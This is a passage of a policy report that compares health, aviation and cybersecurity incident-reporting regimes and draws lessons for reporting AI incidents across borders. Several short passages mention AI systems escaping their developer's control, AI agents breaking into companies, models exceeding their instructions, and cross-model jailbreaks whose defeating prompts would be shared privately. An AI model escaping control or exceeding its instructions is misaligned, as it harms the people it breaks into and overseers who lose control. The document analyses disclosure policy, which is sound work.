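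Only the WHO Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern". He consults the affected countries, and if they have not agreed within 48 hours, he can declare the emergency without their agreement after hearing from an Emergency Committee of outside experts. A declaration allows him to issue non-binding recommendations, which expire after three months unless he renews them. In remarks published by WHO (2026), Tedros said his 2026 Ebola declaration was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening the committee.

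### The first weeks of COVID-19

At the end of December 2019, WHO staff who scan open sources found a report of unexplained pneumonia in the Chinese city of Wuhan. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January 2020. China answered on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, with information on 44 patients. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January, and on 20 January officials confirmed that it was spreading between people. WHO's Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether the outbreak was an international emergency. Director-General Tedros declared one on 30 January, after the committee met again.

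Two reviews reported in 2021. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by the former heads of government Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020. It also found that the Regulations slowed WHO down, and proposed letting WHO publish outbreak information without a government's approval and send investigators at short notice. A committee reviewing the Regulations for WHO, chaired by Lothar Wieler, then head of Germany's public health institute, thought the text was mostly sound but that states applied it poorly. Many contact points, for example, lacked the authority to get information out of their own governments. The committee also suggested a formal alert for events that fall short of an emergency.

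The month after the declaration probably mattered more than the eight days before it, which have attracted a lot of argument. The Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month because most governments waited to see what would happen, even though WHO had issued its highest alert. An earlier alert would have helped only countries that were ready to act on it. The case for the panel's other proposals is stronger, because WHO depended on China for nearly everything it knew in early January.

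### Omicron and the price of reporting early

In November 2021 South African scientists sequencing coronavirus samples noticed a variant with an unusual number of mutations. South Africa reported it to WHO on 24 November and announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. The EU and the United States followed within days, and the American ban covered eight countries, some of which had not yet found the variant. WHO named it Omicron on 26 November. Dutch researchers then found it in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa's report to WHO.

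South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for detecting variants quickly. The bans also threatened its ability to detect them, because laboratories received sequencing chemicals on the flights that had stopped. The United States kept its ban until the end of December, when Omicron was already spreading widely there.

In 2026, countries again restricted travel after an outbreak was reported, against WHO's advice. WHO declared the Ebola emergency on 17 May. In *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), it thanked Congo and Uganda for their "frankness" and advised every country against closing borders or restricting travel. The next day, the United States barred certain non-citizens who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days, according to the CDC's *What Travelers Need to Know About Returning to the United States*.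 *Africa CDC Chief Condemns Ebola Travel Restrictions and Broken Aid Promises* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that 15 countries had restrictions by 28 May, when South Sudan still had no cases. Congo's health minister called the bans "discriminatory" but admitted that his country's first response had been inadequate (The Washington Times, 2026).

The Regulations offer little protection against this. Article 43 lets states go beyond WHO's advice if they give a scientific reason and tell WHO. So a country that reports promptly can expect immediate harm, while other countries get most of the benefit. This undermines the argument that openness is in the reporting country's own interest.

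It is harder to establish whether bans make governments hide later outbreaks. South Africa didn't stop reporting, and its scientists announced two more Omicron lineages in April 2022. In Congo, a test that could not detect the virus explains the delay better than fear of a ban. But a government that decides not to report an outbreak leaves little evidence of its reasons, so the known cases tend to understate the problem.

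For AI, the equivalent of a travel ban would be other governments blocking a model after its home country had reported a flaw in it. Some flaws, including many jailbreaks, affect several companies' models, so customers of the blocked model might switch to a rival with the same flaw that its own government has not reported, much as travellers from the Netherlands kept flying in November 2021.

### The 2024 amendments and the American withdrawal

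After COVID-19, governments proposed more than 300 changes to the Regulations, and on 1 June 2024 they adopted a much smaller set. The amendments create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The amendments also require each country to name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and commit WHO to help countries get vaccines and other products in an emergency. Governments rejected an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency, which would have been the closest thing to a formal early warning. They set up a committee to help states follow the rules but gave it no power to enforce them, and they left Article 43 almost unchanged.

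The amendments took effect on 19 September 2025, but eleven states had rejected them. Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines said they needed their parliaments' approval first, so their rejections may be temporary. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have had political reasons, mostly concern for their sovereignty. The United States had started the process with its own package of proposals in January 2022, and its government welcomed the result in June 2024, as *The United States Endorses Amendments to the International Health Regulations* records. A new administration rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025 (New India Abroad, *US rejects WHO pandemic changes to global health rules*, 2025), one day before the deadline.

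On 22 January 2026 the United States, WHO's largest donor, left the organization. The Regulations apply to WHO members automatically, and it is unclear whether they still bind a state that leaves. The United States kept helping with outbreaks, and by late May the State Department had put more than $112 million into the Ebola response, though it gave that money bilaterally. Nobody has shown that the withdrawal delayed the detection of Ebola. But WHO can now count less on a country with some of the world's best laboratories to answer its questions, and other governments can use the American example to excuse withholding information.

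### Pathogen samples and frontier models

The Regulations require a country to share information about an outbreak, but not samples of the virus. Companies need samples, or at least the genetic sequence, to make tests and vaccines. By early 2007 Indonesia had stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories, because an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to make a vaccine that Indonesians probably could not afford. States settled that dispute in 2011 with a scheme that covers only influenza. Companies that use the samples promise vaccines or other benefits in return.

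The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted on 20 May 2025, is meant to extend this bargain to other pathogens. During a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their production of vaccines, drugs and tests available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation. States left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS), and the agreement cannot open for signature until they adopt the annex. They missed the first deadline. On 22 May 2026 they gave themselves another year, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026).

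In July, negotiators were considering two designs, one from the African countries and one from the EU. Both include a network of laboratories coordinated by WHO, existing databases of genetic sequences, and legally binding contracts. They differ on where samples and data should be kept, on what terms others may have them, and when users start to owe something in return. Negotiators also disagree about how much of each contract to fix in advance. More than 80 states, many of them African, have submitted draft standard contracts. The alternative is to set minimum terms and let WHO negotiate the rest with each manufacturer.

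*As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (Cullinan, 2026) reports the EU negotiator's warning that "ideological polarisation" could derail the agreement. But *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that follows the talks, describes the September round as calm and positions as converging, though the round ended without consensus even on which pathogens to cover. After another round in November, governments again promised a text for the assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

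Patnaik (2026), in *Sovereign Control Over Pathogen Information*, calls such control the crux of the system's design. Once a genetic sequence is in an open database, its country of origin cannot control who uses it or profits from it. Governments would have a similar worry about frontier models, since model weights are just as easy to copy, and even test results can reveal what a model can do and how to get past its safeguards.

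The bargaining positions are different in AI, though. Many dangerous outbreaks begin in poorer countries without large vaccine industries, so richer countries can offer them vaccines in exchange for samples. The most capable AI models belong to companies in the United States and, some months behind, in China. Most other governments want access to those models or warnings about them, but have little to offer in return. A developer can also keep a model to itself as long as nobody steals it, whereas a country is soon no longer the only source of a virus, because the virus spreads and laboratories elsewhere can sequence it.

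Negotiators on AI could still copy the practice of keeping warnings separate from the sharing of material. Congo's neighbours learned about Ebola while diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over who should own samples. Similarly, a government could report that a model had escaped its developer's control without giving anyone access to the model. Another government would need access to check the report or to find out whether its own systems could withstand the model.

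## Aviation: shared accident investigations and confidential reports

When an airliner crashes, several foreign governments have a right to join the investigation, so they do not have to rely on the account of the country where it crashed. Neither the nuclear convention nor the health regulations give outsiders that kind of access. The right comes from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, first adopted the annex in 1951 and has revised it regularly since.

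### Who investigates a crash

Under ICAO's *Annex 13* (2024), the country where an accident happens must investigate it, though it can delegate the work to another country. If the accident happens over the high seas, the country where the aircraft is registered must investigate. The country where the accident happened must also notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the airline's home country, "with a minimum of delay". It must not delay the notice even if details are missing.

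Each of the four can appoint a representative, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer or the airline. They may visit the site, examine the wreckage, see all relevant evidence, attend the reading of the flight recorders and join the discussions about the cause. So when a Boeing jet crashes in Indonesia, American officials and Boeing engineers can work alongside the Indonesian investigators. A country whose citizens died can also send an expert, who has narrower rights.

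An accident is an event in which someone dies or is seriously injured, or the aircraft suffers major structural damage or goes missing. The annex also covers "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly probable but did not happen. Countries must investigate these too if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. By contrast, most policy definitions of an AI incident leave out even near misses this dangerous.

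Investigators must send a preliminary report to the countries involved within 30 days of an accident, and ICAO recommends publishing it when the accident has drawn wide attention. They later send those countries a draft of the final report, which the countries have 30 days to comment on, or 60 if they ask for more time. If the investigators reject a comment, the country that made it can have it printed in an appendix. The final report should be public within a year if possible. Otherwise, the investigating country must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.

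Investigators can recommend safety measures at any stage, and a government that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days, saying what it will do or why it will do nothing. The nuclear and health rules require less definite follow-up, although nobody can force the government to act here either. A country can depart from the annex if it tells ICAO. If it fails to investigate, the other countries involved may ask to take over and can treat no reply within 30 days as consent, but this doesn't entitle them to the wreckage.

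### Keeping the investigation apart from blame

The only objective of an investigation under Annex 13 is to prevent accidents, and it must be separate from any proceedings "to apportion blame or liability". Countries must give investigations to a body independent of their aviation regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to the accident.

The annex protects cockpit voice recordings, witness statements, investigators' opinions and draft reports from uses other than accident investigation. A court can obtain them only if a designated authority decides that the benefit of releasing them outweighs the likely damage to current and future investigations. In legal proceedings, the authority must first find that an important fact can't be established without the record. It also considers whether the record points to gross negligence or a crime. ICAO reasons that people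 will stop talking openly to investigators if their words can be used against them.

Under this arrangement, prosecutors, courts and parliaments can still hold the guilty to account through their own inquiries. Separate bodies handle learning and accountability, in line with Wei and Heim's finding that the two need opposite designs.

### Why pilots report their mistakes to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain after a misunderstanding between its pilots and air traffic control. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the controllers in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told their company, but there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

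The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots had reason to distrust it, because the FAA can fine them or suspend their licences. In April 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, describes NASA as a buffer between those who report and those who police aviation. The FAA still provides most of the money, but NASA pays for the director in order to protect the system's independence, according to NASA (2016).

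According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, pilots who break a rule by mistake and file a report within 10 days will not be fined or suspended, even if the FAA finds out another way and records a violation. This waiver of penalties does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

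Two analysts read each report within five working days. They may call the reporter for more detail, which would be impossible if reports were anonymous from the start. They combine reports of the same event and return the part of the form with the reporter's name to the reporter as proof of filing. They also remove all other identifying details and destroy the original. The resulting record can then go into a public database. NASA says the system has never revealed a reporter's identity.

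If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it. NASA cannot order repairs itself, but one alert in 2023 led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could misread in bad weather. By the end of 2023, NASA had received about 2.07 million reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports.

These reports cannot measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to file them and a crew that never notices its mistake cannot report it. Monthly reports rose from about 400 in the system's early days to 8,841 in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The reference article *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based only on report counts.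 A single report can still show that a chart is wrong.

Britain set up a similar system in 1982 and Canada in 1985. Setting one up for AI would be harder. A pilot is hard to identify among 106,000 reports a year, but a report about an unreleased frontier model could identify the company and perhaps the employee. The FAA also licenses pilots, so it can offer them something valuable in return for reporting. AI engineers need no licence and probably fear their employer more than any regulator, so they would need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality.

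### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, also a MAX, crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board. In both cases new flight-control software called MCAS had wrongly pushed the nose down. MCAS was meant to act when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. The FAA (2021) identified flaws including its use of a single sensor to measure that angle and a reset that let it repeat its command.

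The FAA certified the MAX in March 2017. Foreign regulators who relied on that decision could learn from the FAA only what it knew, which was too little. The FAA later asked experts from nine foreign aviation authorities, NASA and its own staff to review the certification. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge Boeing's work on it. Boeing had made the MCAS software much more aggressive during development without fully updating the safety documents. A description of MCAS was also removed from the draft manual for flight crews in early 2016, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully understand the system.

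Boeing had evidence of the danger in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a wrongful MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

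Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to remind pilots how to regain control. It had already decided that MCAS needed a redesign. In December 2018 its staff estimated that, without a redesign, a future fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years. The FAA let the MAX keep flying because it expected a fix by July 2019.

Spreading the estimated risk evenly over those aircraft and years gives only about a 2% chance of another crash before July, with roughly 350 aircraft in service, which makes that decision easier to understand. But the estimate assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. If one in ten failed, the chance would exceed 20%, and the simulator test was a reason to doubt the lower figure. The FAA's head of aviation safety told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that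 he did not know the details of the analysis, so regulators abroad probably did not either.

### The order in which countries grounded the MAX

| March 2019 | Decisions |
|---|---|
| 10 | Ethiopian Airlines grounds its own MAX aircraft |
| 11 | China grounds 96 aircraft, about a quarter of all those delivered, and Indonesia follows nine hours later; the FAA tells other countries that the MAX can keep flying |
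| 12 | The EU, Britain, Australia, Singapore, India and others ground it |
| 13 | Canada grounds it, followed by the United States |
| 14 | Japan, Russia and Ethiopia's own regulator are among those that follow |

In its notice of 11 March, the FAA let the MAX keep flying and wrote that "we have not been provided data to draw any conclusions". The EU's regulator also had little data, but it grounded the aircraft and gave its lack of direct access to the investigation as one reason. The EU's decision looks better, because a new type of aircraft had crashed twice within five months in similar circumstances. The United States did not let the MAX return to service until November 2020.

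Annex 13 contributed to the lack of information. Countries that take part in an investigation may not reveal its findings without the consent of the country leading it. They can give their own authorities the information needed to act on safety, which helped the FAA but not regulators in countries outside the investigation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that those regulators had to rely on the country that designed the aircraft to act in their interest. The review's members faced the same restrictions because the investigations were still open.

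The investigations met their public deadlines. Indonesia issued its final report on 25 October 2019, four days before the first anniversary of its crash, and Ethiopia published an interim report on 9 March 2020. But the second crash came less than five months after the first, so a final report due within a year could not have been relied on to prevent it. The FAA had enough information by December 2018 to ground the aircraft, so earlier action depended more on its judgement of the risk than on the pace of the investigation.

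### Relying on another country's tests

Countries accept one another's aircraft certificates because repeating all the work would be slow and expensive, and few countries have the expertise to do it. For the same reasons, most governments will probably rely on the developer's home country to evaluate a frontier model. They would then face three of the problems that the Boeing 737 MAX exposed.

First, the testing country may depend on the manufacturer. The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees, and the reviewers heard that some of these employees were under undue pressure. An AI institute that can test a model only in ways the developer permits has a similar weakness. Second, the product can change after the test. MCAS changed during certification, and AI developers can change a model's instructions, tools or safeguards after release.

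Finally, the tests may assume conditions that hold only in the country that runs them. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react immediately to MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review pointed out that this assumption ignored differences in training. US airline pilots need 1,500 hours of flying experience, while some other countries let co-pilots fly with only a commercial licence. Similarly, a model's safeguards might work in English but fail in Amharic, which an American evaluation might never test.

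Besides the institute's verdict, a foreign government therefore needs to know which version of the model the institute tested, what assumptions it made, and what the developer withheld. It also needs the power to act on its own, as China did on 11 March. A government can order a company to block access to a model on the company's servers, but it has no practical way to stop people from using a model whose weights they have already downloaded.

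### What crash investigators have that AI investigators lack

Aircraft of the same type are fairly standard, so what crash investigators learn about one often applies to the others. When the Boeing 737 MAX was grounded, airlines had 387 of them with the same flawed software, and a finding about that software in one plane applied to all. Copies of an AI model can start with identical weights but behave differently depending on their instructions, the tools they can use and any further training by a customer, so a finding about one copy may not apply to another.

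Airliners also carry flight recorders, and Annex 13 gives investigators unrestricted control over them. The nearest equivalent for AI is the logs of what a model received and did. The developer or a cloud provider usually holds these, but no comparable international rule requires them to keep the logs or hand them over to investigators. Someone running downloaded weights may not keep logs at all.

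Aviation also has a settled method. ICAO provides manuals and a common report format that separates facts, analysis and conclusions. AI investigators have one advantage, since they can rerun a model on the same input, whereas nobody can repeat a crash. But the model may respond differently the second time, and researchers still cannot reliably trace its behaviour to a cause inside the network.

Annex 13 also works partly because the country that leads the investigation usually has the wreckage. Other countries need its cooperation, and it needs the manufacturer's expertise. After an AI incident, the model, most of the logs and the engineers who understand them may all be in the developer's country. Letting the harmed country lead the investigation would achieve little unless the developer's government had agreed in advance to provide access to that evidence.

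## Cybersecurity: warnings that can also help an attacker

Unlike a NASA warning to an airport about a misleading runway marking, a warning about a software flaw can make the problem more dangerous, because an attacker who reads it learns where to break in. Security teams have therefore developed rules about who may see a warning and when. Many warnings about frontier models would need similar rules, since anyone who reads a full description of a jailbreak can usually try it.

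### Response teams and the Traffic Light Protocol

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and slowed down thousands of machines, a sizeable part of the internet at the time. A friend posted an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Later that month the US Defense Department set up the first computer emergency response team, at Carnegie Mellon University. Other countries set up their own teams, and in 1990 a group of teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has hundreds of members.

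A national response team acts as a contact point. If a Portuguese hospital finds an intruder in its network, the Portuguese team can send other teams the traces the intruder left, such as the addresses of the servers used and digital fingerprints of the malicious files. The Polish team, for example, passes these to Polish companies, which search their own logs for them. The companies can do this even if nobody knows who the attacker is and the hospital isn't named.

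EU law requires member states' incident-response teams to work together in a network. Elsewhere the exchange is mostly voluntary, but it spans many countries. In *Sleight of hand*, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) report that China's national team has incident-response agreements with at least 31 foreign teams, though China has not published their terms. After Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, broke into American telephone networks, information about the group went to 80 other countries where it had targeted networks, according to Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*.

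Teams mark sensitive messages with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which a British government centre started in 1999 and FIRST has standardised since 2015 (Help Net Security, *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates*). *TLP 2.0 is here* (Kopriva, 2022) explains that organisations' own secrecy classifications are often incompatible, which slows down sharing. TLP replaces them with four labels. RED information is only for the individual recipients, who may not share it even with their colleagues. Recipients may share AMBER information with people in their own organisation and its clients who need to know (a stricter version excludes the clients). They may share GREEN information with other security teams but not publicly, and CLEAR information with anyone.

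Under FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, recipients must get explicit permission from the source to share a warning more widely than its label allows. A team that receives a warning labelled RED about software in a power station therefore cannot alert the station without that permission. TLP has no penalties, so a recipient who ignores a label mainly risks being left out of future warnings.

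Aviation has a similar consent rule, which kept the 737 MAX findings from regulators outside the investigations. TLP is more flexible because the sender chooses a label for each message and can split a warning in two. A government could announce under CLEAR that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons had failed, and send the prompts that defeat them to a few named people at the affected companies under RED.

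### Time to fix a flaw before publication

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the product's maker privately, or goes through a response team if the maker doesn't answer. The maker writes a fix, and the maker and researcher publish at about the same time. Researchers usually set a deadline, because some makers would otherwise never fix the flaw. The Carnegie Mellon team normally waits 45 days before publishing. Google's Project Zero waits 90 days, but only seven if attackers are already using the flaw.

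Once a flaw is made public, attackers can try to exploit it before users install the fix. Withholding the technical details helps only a little, since an attacker can compare the software before and after the fix to see what changed. But users need the warning too, because they cannot protect themselves from a flaw they don't know about. The private period before publication at least means that a fix is available when the flaw is announced.

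### Why the EU asks for three reports

The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers to report "significant" incidents, meaning those that have caused or could cause severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to others. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products and software to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, as well as severe incidents that affect a product's security (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Both laws require reporting in three stages, with a report at each.

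| | NIS2: significant incident | Cyber Resilience Act: exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Within 24 hours | Whether the organisation suspects an attack, and whether other countries could feel the effects | That attackers are using the flaw, and in which EU countries the product is on sale |
| Within 72 hours | A first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces | What the maker knows about the flaw, and what users can do |
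| Final report | Within a month of the second report: the likely cause, the remedies and any effects abroad | Within 14 days of a fix: the flaw's severity and details of the fix |

For a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act, the final report is due within a month.

The three stages follow the order in which facts become available. On the first day, a company knows that something is wrong and perhaps which systems are involved. It does not have to give the cause in the first notice, which answers the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines. Other countries can start checking their own systems without knowing the cause. If the alarm is false, they have lost a few hours, whereas a month's delay could give an intruder time to reach them too.

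Under NIS2, the clock starts when the organisation becomes aware of the incident, although lawyers can still dispute when that was. This also avoids a weakness of the health regulations, under which the 24 hours begin only once officials have finished their assessment. In return for the report, the response team should reply within 24 hours if possible, with advice if the organisation asks for it. Under the directive, reporting does not in itself increase liability. If the incident affects other member states, the authorities must inform them and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

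Filing three reports burdens staff who are busy fighting an intruder, so the threshold for reporting still matters. China combines a shorter deadline with a fairly high threshold. For example, a network operator must report a leak of more than a million citizens' personal data within four hours and submit a comprehensive report later, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025).

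### China's 48-hour rule

A separate Chinese rule covers flaws that may have harmed nobody yet. Since September 2021, companies doing business in China have had to report a flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovering it, usually before a fix exists. Researchers may not publish a flaw before there is a fix unless they coordinate with the maker and the ministry. They also may not release "proof-of-concept" code, which shows how to exploit a flaw. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Most Dangerous Precedent* adds that the rule prevents people from sharing unfixed flaws with anyone except the Chinese government and the product's maker.

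Alibaba's case shows that the rule can conflict with ordinary disclosure. In November 2021 an engineer at its cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool used inside a great many programs, and privately told the foundation that maintains it. The Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) reports that the ministry then suspended a partnership with the company for six months, apparently because Alibaba had not reported the flaw directly and promptly to the ministry.

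Critics say the rule supplies China's hackers with software flaws. Cary and Del Rosso found that the ministry must share the reports with the police and with the national response team, whose own database is open to partner organisations. These partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, and a military contractor with links to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using a growing number of previously unknown flaws and called the new rule a likely reason. In 2017, the security company Recorded Future found that an older database run by the Ministry of State Security published severe flaws late, probably so that its hackers could use them first. After that report, the Ministry of State Security removed the database's historical data.

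The response team published a few hundred flaws a year in its database of industrial control system flaws from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso take this drop as a sign that the ministry was not telling makers about flaws, because makers would have fixed them and the flaws would then have appeared in the database. At least one foreign company that obeyed the rule told them it had received no reports from the ministry about flaws that others had found in its products.

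But there are other explanations for much of this. Cary and Del Rosso concede that Microsoft had less than a year of data. The Atlantic Council found that American sanctions had already sharply reduced the number of flaws that some Chinese companies reported abroad. The rule could also plausibly help defenders. Security companies with access to the reports could learn to detect an attack before a fix exists, though Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that they have this access. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* notes that the rule also allows penalties for makers who leave reported flaws unfixed. And the United States has kept flaws secret for its own spying. One leaked from the National Security Agency, and in 2017 criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. But American agencies have to find or buy such flaws,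 since no general law makes companies hand them over.

It is well established that Chinese intelligence can get the reports, and it likely uses some of them in attacks. However, the public evidence doesn't connect any particular report under the 2021 rule to a particular attack. Foreign companies still have reason to be careful, because they cannot check what happens to a report after they file it.

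### When an early warning may have leaked

Microsoft gives selected security companies details of flaws before it publishes fixes, so they can protect their customers sooner. In 2025 it warned these partners about flaws in SharePoint, its document-sharing software, on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. It first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to teiss' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. Attackers then broke into more than 400 organisations, including the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Microsoft blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state, which China denied.

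The dates made some experts suspect that a partner had leaked the warning. At least a dozen partners were Chinese, and Microsoft had accused one of them of a leak in 2012. But someone could have found the flaws independently, and Microsoft said there were "multiple working theories", according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). In July 2025 Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. These partners now get only a general description, at the same time as the fix. China's reporting law, officially meant to inform the government earlier, has therefore left Chinese security companies with less warning.

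Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, governments also receive reports of unfixed flaws. In October 2023 dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that hackers would target these reports and that governments could misuse them for spying. But the EU law is narrower than the Chinese rule because it covers a flaw only once there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. By then at least one attacker already knows about the flaw, although others may not. In exceptional cases, the first national team to receive a report can also delay passing it to other countries.

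An AI agreement could copy this limit by requiring reports only of dangerous capabilities and jailbreaks that attackers are already using. Reporting all of them to a rival government would give it a list of ways to misuse the models. The narrower duty would reveal much less, but the warnings would come later.

### One catalogue and one American contract

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme gives each publicly known security flaw an identifier, so that defenders in different countries know they are talking about the same one. Security tools and national databases everywhere use these identifiers. Hundreds of companies and other organisations can assign the identifiers, but the American non-profit MITRE runs the programme under a contract with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

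In April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract was about to end and that a break would damage national databases, security tools, incident response and "all manner of critical infrastructure", according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025). The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reports that CISA extended the $57.8 million contract by 11 months at the last minute. The agency later said that the problem had been contract administration, not money. The difference hardly matters to governments that rely on the catalogue, since they had no say in the contract's administration or its funding.

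The immediate danger to the CVE programme's funding has passed. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that MITRE and CISA have renegotiated the contract and that, according to its sources, the programme now has a protected line in CISA's budget. But the catalogue is still under strain, because AI has made flaws easier to find. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that the programme had published more than 67,000 new entries that year by mid-September. One expert told Starks that a growing share lacked a machine-readable name for the affected software, which makes it hard for automated tools to detect whether users have it.

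The European database that ENISA opened in May 2025 gives Europe a fallback, but if the two catalogues diverged, defenders would again have to work out which entries describe the same flaw. Governments that want a shared register of AI incidents could avoid this choice by paying for it jointly from the start.

### Legal protection for companies that share

The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share signs of a cyber threat with the government or one another. The law expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, with some gaps. The latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, and industry groups want one that lasts through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

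A long renewal of the law has support in both parties, but Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the responsible Senate committee, is blocking it until Congress adds a ban on officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. His Democratic counterpart accused him of confusing the law with the agency that shares its initials, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

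The uncertainty seems to have done limited damage. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members had shared data for years and could expect Congress to renew the law, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what newcomers, including many AI developers, would do. Daniel also wants the law to cover new threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a rival model on another model's answers.

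The US government's newest sharing project depends on the same law. In July 2026 it opened Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks them, removes duplicates and coordinates the fixes. An official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle's administrators were still working out how to share details of the flaws without leaking them.

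### Which AI incidents fit

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that Gold Eagle does not take incident reports. Existing cybersecurity channels could still handle much of what governments would want to tell each other about AI.

| Event | Existing channel | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies a model's weights | Response teams, under TLP | Information on what the stolen model can do |
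| The software that runs a model has a flaw | Coordinated disclosure and a CVE entry | Very little |
| An AI agent breaks into a company | The victim's report of an intrusion | Which model did it, and why |
| Someone finds a new jailbreak | Private notice to developers | A reliable fix |
| A model exceeds its instructions without exploiting a flaw | None | Nearly everything |

Notifying a developer privately before publishing a flaw works only partly for jailbreaks. An ordinary software flaw affects certain versions of a program, and an update can remove it. A jailbreak may work on several companies' models, succeed only some of the time, and work again with slightly different wording after the developer has trained the model to refuse it. Developers also cannot update copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A private notice still gives a developer time to add a filter, but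 neither the developer nor the person reporting the jailbreak can be sure when it is safe to publish.

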